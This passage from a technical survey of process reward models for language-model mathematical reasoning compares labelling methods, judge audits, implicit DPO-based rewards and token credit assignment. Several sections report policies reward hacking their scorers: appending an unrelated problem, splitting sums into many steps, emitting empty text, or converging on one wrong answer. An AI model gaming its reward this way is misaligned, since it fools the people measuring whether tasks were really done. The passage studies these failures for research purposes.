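A more radical saving is to stop finishing the solutions. Lee, Hong and Lee (2026), in *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information*, ask how much a step raises the probability that a language model gives to the right answer, compared with its effect on wrong answers. Write $a$ for the right answer and $\tilde a_1, \dots, \tilde a_M$ for plausible wrong ones. The label for step $y_i$ of problem $x$ starts from

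$$r_i = \log\frac{p(a \mid x, y_i)}{p(a \mid x)} \;-\; \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\log\frac{p(\tilde a_m \mid x, y_i)}{p(\tilde a_m \mid x)}.$$

Each logarithm is a pointwise mutual information, which measures how much more probable an answer becomes given the step. Suppose a step raises the right answer's probability from 0.10 to 0.30 and lowers each wrong answer's from 0.10 to 0.05. Then $r_i = \log 3 + \log 2 \approx 1.79$. If the step tripled the probability of the right and wrong answers alike, $r_i$ would be zero, because the model would be more likely to give an answer but no more likely to favor the right one over the wrong ones. Lee and colleagues use four wrong answers, average over four wordings of the prompt and rescale the result to lie between 0 and 1.

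The comparison with wrong answers is essential. A PRM trained on both terms scored a correct step above a wrong one 76.5% of the time. A PRM trained on the first term alone did so 41.9% of the time, which is below the 50% expected from guessing.

Reading off these probabilities instead of generating eight rollouts per step cut labelling time by 84% and generated tokens by 98%. The PRM trained on the resulting labels also found errors better than one trained on rollout labels, with an average first-error F1 of 34.6 against 27.7. Labels for early steps were noisy because the model is still far from an answer. Using rollouts for the first step and the formula for the rest raised the F1 to 36.8 and still saved 70% of the time. These F1 scores are low for ProcessBench and come from one small PRM and 80,000 solutions, so the results are better evidence that the method saves computation than that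 its labels are good. The formula also measures something closer to progress than to correctness, so a sound step that only restates the problem would score about zero before rescaling.

Rizvi and colleagues replace rollouts with a model that compares each step with a reference solution and explains its judgement. On MATH, this used 2.3 times fewer tokens than rollouts and was about equally accurate, at 76.2%. It recognised more of the correct steps than rollouts did but fewer of the wrong ones, so the two methods might work better together.

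### Known answers and capable policies

All these methods need a final answer that a program can check, and the comparison in *SPARE* also needs a full worked solution. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that the methods in their current form therefore can't be used for open-ended tasks.

The labels also depend on the skill of the model that supplies the rollouts or probabilities. In Wang and colleagues' tests, larger models gave labels closer to the human ones. When they removed the tested questions from the training data of the model that finished the solutions, its labels became markedly worse. They concluded that such a model should learn the questions in advance, which is a drawback when labels are needed for new problems.

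If a problem is too hard for the policy, every rollout fails and every step is labelled wrong. Lee and colleagues left out extremely difficult problems for this reason, and Luo and colleagues dropped questions that were too hard or too easy. A better policy can solve harder problems, but it also recovers from more mistakes. If the chance that a rollout recovers from a given mistake rises from 5% to 20%, the chance that at least one of eight rollouts does so, which gets the mistake labelled right, rises from 34% to 83%.

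## Labels and scores from models that check each step

A language model can also evaluate each step of a solution directly, without rollouts or a known answer. Developers can have it label a large set of solutions and train a smaller PRM on the labels, or they can use the model itself as the PRM, in which case it may generate its reasoning before each verdict. The labelling is done only once, but a PRM that writes out its reasoning has to do so for every solution it scores.

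### Labels that two methods agree on

Zhang and colleagues on the Qwen team tried a judge on the 860,000 solutions they had already labelled with rollouts. A Qwen model with 72 billion parameters judged every step, and they trained a 7-billion-parameter PRM on its verdicts. The PRM's average first-error F1 on ProcessBench was 46.5, between the 40.1 they got from rollout labels and the 56.5 they got from the human labels in PRM800K. The three PRMs made different kinds of mistakes, as the easiest and hardest test sets show:

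| Source of labels | GSM8K: first errors found | GSM8K: sound solutions passed | Omni-MATH: first errors found | Omni-MATH: sound solutions passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts | 62.3% | 91.2% | 12.1% | 54.4% |
| Model judge | 44.0% | 99.0% | 22.3% | 95.4% |
| People | 53.1% | 95.3% | 29.8% | 86.3% |

The PRM trained on the judge's labels rarely rejected a sound solution, but it missed most errors, especially on hard problems. It learned only some of the judge's ability to find errors. When tested directly, the judge, a 72-billion-parameter model, found the first error in 36.6% of the flawed Omni-MATH solutions and had an average score of 61.2 across the four sets.

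The team then combined the two automatic methods through "consensus filtering", which keeps a solution only if the rollouts and the judge place the first error at the same step or both find no error. About 40% of the 860,000 solutions passed. A PRM trained on the solutions that passed was much better at finding errors than one trained on all the rollout labels, and about as good as one trained on the judge's labels for the full set. The filter shortens training, but both methods still have to label every solution first.

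Agreement between the judge and the rollouts is good evidence only if the two methods make different mistakes. A nine-step solution has ten possible verdicts, since the error can be at any one of the nine steps or there can be no error. Suppose the judge is right 70% of the time and the rollouts 50%, independently of each other, and that when wrong, each picks at random among the nine wrong verdicts. They then agree on the right verdict for 35% of solutions and on the same wrong one for under 2%. Keeping only the solutions where they agree retains 37% of them, and 95% of the retained labels are right.

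Suppose that one solution in ten misleads both methods in the same way, for example because it contains a subtle mistake that the judge misses and the rollouts usually repair. The filter then keeps 43% of the solutions, but only 73% of the labels are right. A developer who sees only the share of solutions kept could hardly tell the two cases apart. Shared mistakes are a real possibility because Qwen models wrote the solutions, produced the rollouts and did the judging.

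The filter also removes most solutions like the boat example. When the judge flags a wrong step but the rollouts still reach the right answer, the two methods disagree and the filter drops the solution. Even so, the team's released 7-billion-parameter PRM, trained on a larger filtered set, learned to catch such errors. Among ProcessBench solutions to Omni-MATH problems that reach the right answer through a wrong step, it located the error in 56.0%, compared with 28.2% for the PRM trained on PRM800K. The released PRM's average first-error F1 was 73.5.

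### Audits of a judge's labels

Developers who label data with a judge sometimes have people check a sample. In *PRO-Step*, Kim, Lee and Kim (2026) trained a PRM for a model that answers questions by searching Wikipedia. A reasoning model, QwQ-32B, labelled 109,664 steps as good or bad. Members of the research team then labelled 50 complete attempts by the same criteria and agreed with QwQ-32B on 84% of the steps.

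The audit is small, so it shows only that the labels are not wildly wrong. Attempts averaged 3.5 steps, so the team checked about 175 steps. Allowing for sampling error alone, the true agreement could be anywhere from 79% to 89%. The actual range is wider because steps from the same attempt tend to be right or wrong together. QwQ-32B labelled 64% of all steps as good. If the auditors labelled the same share as good, the two would agree on 54% of steps by chance, and Cohen's κ would be about 0.65. The auditors also belonged to the team that wrote the criteria, so the audit doesn't test whether an outsider would read the criteria the same way.

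In a second audit, agreement between two models varied widely by type of step. Kim and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 relabel 500 steps, and it agreed with the original labelling model on 81% of them (κ = 0.61). Agreement was highest for final answers (κ = 0.82), partly because the labelling prompt included the correct answer. It was lower for searches (κ = 0.52) and lowest for steps of pure reasoning (κ = 0.12). Reasoning steps make up only 0.5% of the PRO-Step training data, so the disagreement does little harm there. But they are the steps most like a line of mathematics, and the audit covered only 50 of them.

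Agreement with people also depends on what the judge has to do. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models*, found that GPT-4o agreed with people 88% of the time when it compared two candidate steps, but only 32% of the time when it scored whole solutions. Part of the gap comes from the format, because a random guess is more likely to be right with two options than on a longer scale. They then trained their own models to compare steps and measured accuracies of 92% to 96%. The correct answers for that test came from a PRM and OpenAI's o1, and the researchers kept only the pairs on which these two agreed. These accuracies therefore measure how well the trained models reproduce other models' judgements on fairly clear cases.

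### Scorers that write out their checks

A generative PRM writes its judgement of each step as text instead of outputting a number, so it can reason first. *Process Reward Models That Think* (Khalifa and colleagues, 2025) introduces ThinkPRM, a generative PRM trained on data labelled with the help of reference answers. *ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025) reports that generative PRMs with long chains of reasoning can match or beat ordinary PRMs trained on far more step labels.

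Rahman and colleagues wanted to avoid using reference answers as well. They took 8,000 mathematics problems and had a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model write eight solutions to each. A 32-billion-parameter model then checked every solution 16 times, explaining and judging each step, and produced about a million written checks in total. The majority of the 16 verdicts on each step became its label. The researchers then randomly picked one written check that matched the majority on every step and used it as the training example.

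They trained the 14-billion-parameter model on these examples in two formats. One version writes only "correct" or "incorrect" for each step, followed by a verdict on the whole solution. The other explains each verdict before giving it. The first-error F1 scores on ProcessBench depended on how the labels were made:

| How the checking model made the labels | Verdicts only | Reasons, then verdicts |
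|---|---|---|
| One check per solution | 63.9 | 59.8 |
| One check, with the reference answer | 66.4 | 63.2 |
| Majority of 16 checks on each step | 67.5 | 65.7 |

Sixteen checks without the correct answer gave better labels than one check with it. Rahman and colleagues explain that a checker given the correct answer judges steps by the result, passing flawed steps when the solution's final answer is right and rejecting sound ones when it is wrong. If they are right, Kim and colleagues may have made QwQ-32B's labels for intermediate steps worse by giving it the correct answer.

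Writing out reasons lowered the score in every row, although it is the part of a check that takes the most computation. Rahman and colleagues include a sample check in their prompt, with about 130 words of comment on a three-step solution. The scorer needs one pass through the model for each token it writes, whereas an ordinary PRM scores the whole solution in a single pass.

The version that gives reasons was slightly worse at locating errors than the verdicts-only version, but it provided a better reward for reinforcement learning. A policy trained on its final verdicts averaged 47.4% on six mathematics tests, compared with 44.1% for a policy trained with the verdicts-only version and 43.9% for one trained with a check of the final answer.

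Policies also learned to exploit the written verdicts. Some attempted the problem and then appended an unrelated one they could solve. The scorer judged the appended problem and gave full marks, while accuracy on real tests fell almost to zero. Rahman and colleagues stopped this by rejecting any response with more than one answer or with text after the answer. In another experiment they rewarded the share of steps judged correct, and the policy began to split simple sums into many steps, which lengthened one solution from 19 steps to 39.

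### A PRM trained without labels

Gadetsky and colleagues use neither human labels, nor known answers, nor written verdicts. They start from the probabilities that a language model gives to two marks, "+" for a correct step and "−" for an incorrect one. Write $p_t^{+}$ and $p_t^{-}$ for these probabilities after step $t$, scaled to add up to 1. The score for the proposal that the first error is at step $j$ is

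$$S(j) = \sum_{t<j} \log p_t^{+} + \log p_j^{-}.$$

For the proposal that there is no error, the sum runs over all the steps and the last term disappears. Suppose the model gives "+" probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 to the three steps of a solution:

| Proposed first error | Product of probabilities | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 0.1 | −2.30 |
| Step 2 | 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 | −1.02 |
| Step 3 | 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.38 | −0.97 |
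| None | 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.16 | −1.82 |

Step 3 wins, but only just. To get more reliable judgements, Gadetsky and colleagues score about 13 solutions together. They put the solutions one after another in a single text, each with its proposed marks, and average the scores:

$$S(j_1, \dots, j_N) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\Big(\sum_{t<j_n} \log p_{n,t}^{+} + \log p_{n,j_n}^{-}\Big).$$

The probabilities for each solution now depend on the marked solutions before it, which the model treats as worked examples. If every solution has its first step marked wrong, or none has any error marked, the model picks up the pattern and the score can be high whatever the solutions contain. The researchers therefore subtract a penalty when more than about three-quarters of a batch falls into these two patterns.

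The PRM is the same language model with some added trainable parameters. For each solution it outputs a probability for every possible position of the first error. Training draws a position $j_n$ from these probabilities for each solution, computes the joint score with the original model, and adjusts the PRM to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\big[S(j_1, \dots, j_N)\big] + \frac{\gamma}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} H_n.$$

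$H_n$ is the entropy of the PRM's probabilities for solution $n$, which is high when the PRM spreads them over many positions. The entropy term keeps the PRM from concentrating its probability on one position too early. With $\gamma = 1$, the PRM put almost all its probability on a single position in each solution within 400 training steps, and with $\gamma = 9$ it gave all positions nearly equal probability, so the researchers used 3. They trained the PRM on the solutions in PRM800K with the labels removed. Once trained, it scores each solution separately, like any other PRM.

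They compared it with reading the most probable first error straight off the model's marks, one solution at a time. ScalePRM's results supply another comparison, since Rahman and colleagues list scores for the same model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, prompted as an ordinary judge. These are the first-error F1 scores:

| Test set | Marks read off directly | Unsupervised PRM | Same model prompted as a judge |
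|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 49.8 | 58.3 | 69.3 |
| MATH | 42.8 | 52.6 | 53.3 |
| OlympiadBench | 29.4 | 42.7 | 45.0 |
| Omni-MATH | 26.6 | 39.8 | 41.3 |

The trained PRM scored 8.5 to 13.3 points higher than the raw marks, but it still did worse on every set than the model it was trained from did when asked to judge. When choosing the best of eight answers, it averaged 60.1% across three test sets, about the same as nine PRMs trained with supervision, whose averages ranged from 60.0% to 60.8%. That range is too narrow to show much about which PRM is better.

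More surprisingly, the unsupervised PRM was less prone to reward hacking in reinforcement learning than a supervised one. Gadetsky and colleagues trained a second PRM on the human labels in PRM800K, with the same base model and architecture, and used each PRM to reward three Qwen policies. All three hacked the supervised PRM, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B collapsed within 50 iterations. Policies learned to output empty or meaningless text, which this PRM scored highly. With the unsupervised PRM, the two policies that specialise in mathematics finished training with no sign of hacking. The third, Qwen2.5-7B, hacked it later and more mildly, by writing one correct opening step and then stopping, which earned rewards of 0.94 to 0.99.

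To find the cause, the researchers used the unsupervised PRM to label PRM800K, then trained a new PRM on those labels with standard supervised training. Qwen2.5-7B no longer learned to give empty answers, but instead exploited the new PRM by packing a complete solution into one long step. The difference therefore seems to come from the labels rather than the training method, though nobody has explained which feature of the labels matters. The finding is based on one pair of PRMs and three fairly small policies from a single family.

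### Labels from a planner

Grading steps doesn't require a judge when software can work out the right answer to each one, as in Pisano and Navigli's planning puzzles. At each position, their program grades several random moves, makes an optimal move, and repeats until it reaches the goal. Templates turn the moves into English.

They added the puzzles to the training data of four PRMs and tested them on ProcessBench and on the non-mathematical part of MR-Ben, which covers biology, physics, medicine, chemistry and logic. The figures are average first-error F1 scores, before and after adding the puzzles:

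| Original training data | Base model | ProcessBench | MR-Ben without mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen team's consensus-filtered data | Qwen | 73.5 → 73.6 | 28.2 → 31.8 |
| PRM800K | Qwen | 60.6 → 62.9 | 27.6 → 33.5 |
| PRM800K | Llama | 46.9 → 49.3 | 25.9 → 35.7 |
| Math-Shepherd rollout labels | Qwen | 30.4 → 44.0 | 4.6 → 18.4 |

Pisano and Navigli report an average relative gain of 13.4% on ProcessBench, but most of it comes from the PRM with the noisiest labels, which improved by 45%. The puzzles made almost no difference to the strongest PRM in mathematics. The gains in other subjects are more consistent. The puzzles also added about 800,000 labelled steps, so some of the improvement may come from having more data rather than from the data's precision.

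The puzzles are also useful as a test because their labels are exact. On a type of puzzle left out of the added training data, the Qwen team's PRM initially found the first error in 9.5% of flawed solutions and accepted every correct one. After training on the other puzzles, it found the first error in 83.1% of flawed solutions. Its ability to check mathematics had hardly carried over to puzzle moves before this training, though the stilted template English may have contributed to the low initial score.

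### Can judges replace people?

For solutions like those in ProcessBench, the answer is largely yes, since OpenAI's o1-mini scored about as well there as one of the experts would have. But that result covers only solutions on which the experts could agree, and it doesn't show how well cheaper judges perform, which supply most of the training labels described here.

Taking the majority of repeated checks by one judge reduces random errors but doesn't correct mistakes the judge makes consistently. Rahman and colleagues labelled 788 steps themselves without seeing the judge's labels, a larger and more careful audit than the one for PRO-Step. A single check matched their labels on 76% of steps, and the majority of 16 checks on 89%. If each check had an independent 76% chance of being right on every step, a majority of 16 would be right about 98% of the time. Apart from any errors in the researchers'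 own labels, the gap between 89% and 98% comes from many checks repeating the same mistakes.

Errors that the judge shares with the policy are harder to measure. A judge trained on data similar to the policy's may accept the false steps that the policy tends to write. Some evidence suggests that these shared errors do less harm than might be expected. When Rahman and colleagues had the 14-billion-parameter model check its own solutions, the resulting PRM scored 65.1 on ProcessBench, 2.4 points below the one trained on the larger model's labels. In the self-rewarding experiments by Zhang and colleagues at Nanjing University and Microsoft, a single model wrote candidate steps, compared them and was trained on the resulting preferences. Over three rounds, the 7-billion-parameter version's average score on six mathematics tests rose from 51.3% to 55.7%.

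Neither result shows which errors the judge missed. The self-rewarding model did not get better at judging, and its solutions to MATH problems went from an average of 9.4 steps to 5.2 longer ones, which the researchers link partly to the judge's preferences. A direct test would have the judge solve each problem too, and would compare how often it misses mistakes it also makes with how often it misses other mistakes.

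The audits also become unreliable on problems that people find hard. Even with reference solutions, the first three ProcessBench experts agreed on the first error in fewer than half of the flawed Omni-MATH solutions included in the set. Developers can then fall back on agreement between models, but a policy can learn to produce agreement without being right. Rahman and colleagues rewarded a policy whenever its answer matched the majority of its own 16 attempts. This worked as well as checking against the true answers for about 150 training steps. Then accuracy collapsed because the policy had learned to give the same wrong answer every time. The researchers could detect the collapse only because they had the true answers.

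## Token rewards learned from judgements of whole responses

The methods so far all need a person, a batch of rollouts or a model judge to assess individual steps. A scorer can instead learn only from labels on whole responses and still score every token. A language model computes the probability of a response token by token, so a reward built from those probabilities can be split into one score per token. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, trained PRMs this way with a small fraction of the compute that rollout labels require, though it is less clear what the token scores measure.

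### The implicit reward

Start with two copies of a language model. The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ stays fixed, and training changes the other copy, $\pi_\theta$. The implicit reward of a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ compares the probabilities that the two models give it:

$$r_\theta(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t, \qquad r_t = \beta\big[\log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid s_t)\big].$$

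Here $s_t$ is the prompt plus the tokens before $y_t$. The reward, scaled by the constant $\beta$, is positive if training has made the response more probable and negative if less probable. The second equality holds because the probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its $T$ tokens, and the logarithm of a product is a sum. Each term $r_t$ is the implicit reward of one token.

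Here is a response of two tokens, with $\beta = 0.1$:

| | Probability under the reference | Probability after training | Ratio | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First token | 0.3 | 0.6 | 2 | +0.07 |
| Second token | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.5 | −0.07 |
| Whole response | 0.12 | 0.12 | 1 | 0 |

Both models give the whole response the same probability, so its reward is zero, although the first token gains and the second loses.

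To train the scorer, Yuan and colleagues pass the total through $\sigma$ and use the same cross-entropy loss as for a PRM, but with one label for the whole response (1 if the final answer is right, 0 if it is wrong) and none for individual tokens or steps. After training, the user adds up the token rewards within each step to get the step's score.

### The link to direct preference optimisation

If the training data are pairs of responses, one preferred to the other, the same reward leads to direct preference optimisation (DPO). *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced it as a way to train a policy on people's preferences without reinforcement learning or a separate reward model. The derivation starts from the usual training goal, which is the average reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the reference. For a given reward $R$, as *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*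 (2025) sets out, the best policy is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{R(x, y)/\beta},$$

where $Z(x)$ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

$$R(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The last term is the same for every response to a prompt. The standard loss for preferences depends only on the difference between two scores, so this term cancels, leaving

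$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^{+} \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^{+} \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^{-} \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^{-} \mid x)}\right).$$

This is the ordinary reward-model loss with the implicit reward in place of $R$. People normally use DPO to get the policy, but Yuan and colleagues keep the reward and point out that it doesn't depend on using pairs.

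### Partial sums as values

Let $q_t = r_1 + \dots + r_t$ be the sum of the token rewards so far. Yuan and colleagues prove that

$$q_t = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{\le t})}\!\left[e^{r_\theta(x, y)/\beta}\right].$$

In words, let the reference model finish the response in every possible way and take an average of the final rewards that favours the higher ones. The proof rests on one fact. Averaged over the reference's choices, the probability ratio of the next token is

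$$\sum_v \pi_{\text{ref}}(v)\,\frac{\pi_\theta(v)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(v)} = \sum_v \pi_\theta(v) = 1.$$

The remaining tokens therefore multiply the ratio by 1 on average, leaving only the ratio of the tokens already written. In this sense, the partial sum acts as a value, and each token's reward, $q_t - q_{t-1}$, acts as progress. In the example, the first token raises the value from 0 to 0.07 and the second lowers it back to 0.

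This average always lies between the plain average of the final rewards, which soft rollout labels estimate, and their maximum, which hard labels estimate. Yuan and colleagues argue that soft labels are too low on difficult problems and hard labels are too high, so a value in between could be more accurate.

That argument is weaker than it seems, because the formula holds for any two language models, even if neither was trained to recognise a right answer. The formula averages the scorer's own final reward, so the partial sums are only as good as the totals the scorer would give to every likely ending.

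The total reward can rank responses, but applying $\sigma$ to it, as the loss does, doesn't give the probability that a response is right. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.05, the value Yuan and colleagues used, and 45% of the reference model's solutions are right. Training can raise the combined probability of right solutions from 0.45 to at most 1, a factor of 2.2. The average reward of the reference model's right solutions is therefore at most 0.05 × log 2.2 = 0.04, which $\sigma$ turns into 0.51.

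*From r to Q* (2024) connects preference learning with Q-functions. A Q-function gives, for each possible next token, the total reward to expect after choosing it. For a fixed reference policy, every way of rewarding tokens has exactly one optimal Q-function, and the reverse also holds. The proof works backwards from the end of the response. Once the values of all later states are known, the reward of a token follows from

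$$r(s_t, a_t) = Q^*(s_t, a_t) - V^*(s_{t+1}),$$

where $V^*$ is the value of the text after the token. So a model that has learned a Q-function from preferences also contains a reward for each token. This does not show that it has learned the right Q-function, since preferences between whole responses fit many of them.

### What the method costs and how well it chooses

Yuan and colleagues used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to generate eight solutions to each of 33,000 mathematics problems, then checked the final answers. Their own version of Math-Shepherd took 38.8 times as much computation as the implicit PRM, including both data collection and training.

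They then used the scorers to choose among 4, 16 or 64 solutions to MATH problems from each of three policies, taking a solution's lowest step score as its overall score. These are the averages over the nine settings:

| How the answer was chosen | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Implicit PRM, trained with DPO on pairs | 50.4% |
| Best of six open reward models | 49.1% |
| Implicit PRM, trained on single right-or-wrong labels | 48.4% |
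| Their version of Math-Shepherd | 47.8% |
| Probabilities of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, without further training | 45.8% |
| Implicit PRM, trained with KTO, another preference method | 45.7% |
| One attempt, no choice | 39.1% |

The DPO version did best and took far less compute to train than the rollout-based PRM. But the choice of loss matters, since the KTO version did no better than a model with no reward training. When used without voting, neither the KTO version nor the one trained on single labels beat plain majority voting.

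Ranking solutions by the Llama model's own probabilities, without further training, achieved more than half of the best scorer's gain over a single attempt, though Meta had already trained that model on preferences. Yuan and colleagues also tried leaving the reference model out of both training and scoring, and accuracy hardly changed, at 50.2%. This saves computation, since choosing an answer with two models took 10% to 50% more computation overall. The small change in accuracy also weakens the theory as an explanation of the results, because without a reference model the partial sum is just the scaled log-probability of the text so far, which is hard to read as a forecast of the final answer.

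Further training on step labels from rollouts did not help either, and the average was about 50.1%. Yuan and colleagues warn against concluding that step labels are useless, since these labels were noisy and their training method may not have been the best.

An implicit PRM is still a language model, so it can write solutions as well as score them. The DPO version solved only 25.8% of the test problems, down from 45.2% for the reference model it started from. Training had therefore made wrong solutions more probable overall, so the wrong solutions the model tends to write have a positive implicit reward on average. This affects the partial sums because they depend on the model's total rewards for every possible ending, including endings unlike its training data. A scorer can misjudge such text even if it ranks the reference's solutions fairly well.

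*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) suggests one reason why training on one solution may do little to raise the implicit reward of a similar, sound solution in unfamiliar wording. It gives a formula for how raising the implicit reward of one response affects that of another. The formula includes a factor for each pair of tokens, one from each response, and this factor tends to be higher when the two tokens are the same.

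### Dividing a finished reward model's score

Other methods start from an ordinary reward model and divide its score for a complete response among the tokens.

One method divides a response's score among its tokens in proportion to the reward model's attention weights, which determine how much each earlier token contributes to the model's current output. If the response scores 2 and a token has 5% of the attention, that token gets a reward of 0.1. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) object in *S2T-RLHF* that attention may not reflect what a token contributes to the score. Attention weights are also never negative, so every token in a response with a positive score gets a positive reward, including any that state something false.

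*Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) briefly describes RED, a method that can give tokens negative rewards. RED applies the reward model's scoring layer to the model's internal state after every token, not only the last, and rewards each token by the change in score. If a token lowers the score from 1.2 to 0.9, its reward is −0.3. However, the reward model was trained to score complete responses, so its scores for unfinished ones may mean little.

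Zhang (2025), in *Towards better dense rewards in Reinforcement Learning Applications*, gives that weakness as a reason to use Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff. The rule credits each piece of text with the change in score from adding it, averaged over every possible order of adding the pieces. Suppose a response has two sentences. The first alone scores 1, the second alone 0.2, both together 2, and an empty response 0. The first sentence adds 1 if it is added first and 1.8 if it is added second, so its share is 1.4. The second sentence gets the remaining 0.6. In its standard form, the rule needs a score for every combination of pieces, or 1,024 scores for ten sentences, and many of those combinations are also odd texts.

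Chen and colleagues divide a response's score among its tokens in two stages, because they argue that people judge sentences rather than tokens. First, they replace each sentence with several variants and measure how the reward model's score changes. They use these changes to estimate each sentence's influence, then apply a bargaining formula to convert the influences into shares of the total score. Second, a small network splits each sentence's share among its tokens, using weights that add up to 1. If a response scores 2, a sentence with a 60% share gets 1.2, and a token with a quarter of that sentence's weight gets 0.3.

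GPT-4o-mini, acting as a judge, preferred the responses of a policy trained this way to those of a policy trained with attention shares by 51.5% to 38.0%, with the rest tied. It preferred them to those of a policy trained with Shapley values by 48.1% to 43.1%. These comparisons are between finished policies, so they don't show that the right sentences got the credit. The formula keeps every share positive, so even a bad sentence in a good response gets a positive share. The small network learns its weights during reinforcement learning, without human judgements of individual tokens.

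Hu and colleagues use the reward model's gradient instead. For each token, they estimate how much the score would rise if the policy made that token slightly more probable, and they give more weight to the tokens where the planned update should help most. In all four settings, their policies beat ones trained with equal credit for every token. Their ablations indicate that the gain depends on giving each weight to the right position, which is at least indirect evidence that the weights carry information about particular tokens.

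*ARCA* (Lafuente-Mercado, 2026) describes a problem for any method that weights tokens by the log-ratio. Many developers save memory by using LoRA, which trains only a small set of added parameters. This keeps the policy close to the reference, so the log-ratios are tiny. After rescaling, the weights can be nearly equal or concentrated on a few positions unrelated to the task. *ARCA* instead weights each token by how much the added parameters change the model's internal state at that token.

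### Many splits, one total

The main objection to all these methods is that a label on the whole response constrains only the total. In the two-token example, rewards of +0.07 and −0.07 add up to zero, but so do 0 and 0, or −0.5 and +0.5. More generally, let $\Phi$ be any function of partial text that is zero for an empty response and for a complete one. Replacing every token reward by

$$r'_t = r_t + \Phi(y_{\le t}) - \Phi(y_{<t})$$

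leaves the total of every response unchanged, because the added terms cancel. No set of whole-response labels, however large, can distinguish $r'$ from $r$. Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, make this objection to the implicit PRM, and Chen and colleagues call the derivation of token rewards from one total "ill-posed".

In theory, if the scorer has the correct total for every possible response, only one set of token rewards fits the implicit reward. This is because its token rewards come from probabilities, and the probabilities of all possible next tokens must add up to 1 at every point. Suppose the reference can end a response in two equally likely ways and $\beta$ is 0.1. If both complete responses have a total of +0.04, the opening must receive all of it, because the model cannot make both endings more probable at once. If one total is +0.04 and the other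 about −0.07, the opening gets roughly zero and the endings account for the difference. The same reasoning, applied backwards from the last token, rules out every $\Phi$ except zero.

In practice the scorer sees only eight solutions to a problem and has to generalise beyond them. Varied data help, especially responses that share an opening and end differently, since these show where the outcome changed. Attention shares and Shapley values also give a single split of a response's total score among its tokens, but that split follows from a conventional rule and may not match how a reader would divide the score.

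With labels for final answers, even the theoretically correct split would measure a form of progress, not whether a step is right.

### Tests against marked errors

The closest thing to a direct test comes from two open models with 7 billion parameters each, EurusPRM-Stage1 and EurusPRM-Stage2, which use the implicit reward. The Qwen team ran both on ProcessBench:

| Scorer | GSM8K: first errors found | GSM8K: sound solutions passed | Omni-MATH: first errors found | Omni-MATH: sound solutions passed | Average first-error F1 |
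|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EurusPRM-Stage1 | 46.9% | 42.0% | 21.9% | 24.5% | 31.2 |
| EurusPRM-Stage2 | 51.2% | 44.0% | 23.1% | 19.1% | 31.3 |
| Math-Shepherd's released PRM | 32.4% | 91.7% | 14.2% | 73.0% | 31.5 |
| PRM trained on PRM800K | 53.1% | 95.3% | 29.8% | 86.3% | 56.5 |

Both averages are close to that of Math-Shepherd's PRM and far below that of the PRM trained on PRM800K. The implicit PRMs find more errors than Math-Shepherd's but reject most sound solutions, even to school word problems. The target alone can't easily explain this, since a correct step in an easy problem should leave the chance of success high. A likelier cause is that correct steps score close to zero, so a little noise makes some of them look like mistakes. If each step of a sound nine-step solution has a 10% chance of being wrongly flagged, the solution passes only 39% of the time.

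The two models were also poor at choosing answers. When picking the best of eight, they averaged 61.6% and 62.0% over seven test sets, compared with 66.2% for majority voting. Yuan and colleagues got better results with other policies and other data, so the method's performance seems to vary considerably between settings.

Zhang and colleagues at ShanghaiTech compared how well an implicit PRM, an ORM and an ordinary PRM score complete and partial solutions, training all three on the same data from Llama-3.1-8B. When choosing among 128 complete MATH solutions, the implicit PRM reached 45.8% and the ORM 45.6%. In beam search, which extends several partial solutions at once and keeps only the highest-scoring ones, the implicit PRM reached 34.1% with 100 samples, the ORM 36.7% and the ordinary PRM 39.5%. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B as the starting model, the beam search figures were 52.6%, 60.7% and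 60.1%, respectively. A scorer with usable totals but unreliable partial scores would produce this pattern. However, the researchers were promoting a rival method and built the implicit PRM themselves.

All of these tests concern steps. Nobody seems to have compared implicit rewards for single tokens with errors that people marked word by word, although some researchers have people mark spans of text and use those marks as training rewards.

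A token score can also be tested against real continuations. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment, treats ratios of this kind as only proxies for a token's effect until they are calibrated this way. A tester would replace the token with a different one, have the same policy finish both versions many times, and compare the results. If the model uses tools, the tester must also restore everything outside the text, such as the state of a web page, to what it was before the token. Otherwise it may be impossible to determine even whether the token helped or hurt. For example, if a model searched the web only when some hidden condition held, and succeeded every time, its record would be consistent with searching being either helpful or harmful.

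## Choosing between answers and finding errors

People use a finished PRM to pick the best of several solutions and to find the step where a solution goes wrong. A PRM that is good at one task may not be good at the other. When the Qwen team compared three sources of training labels in 2025, the ranking for picking solutions was the reverse of the ranking for finding errors.

### From many scores to one

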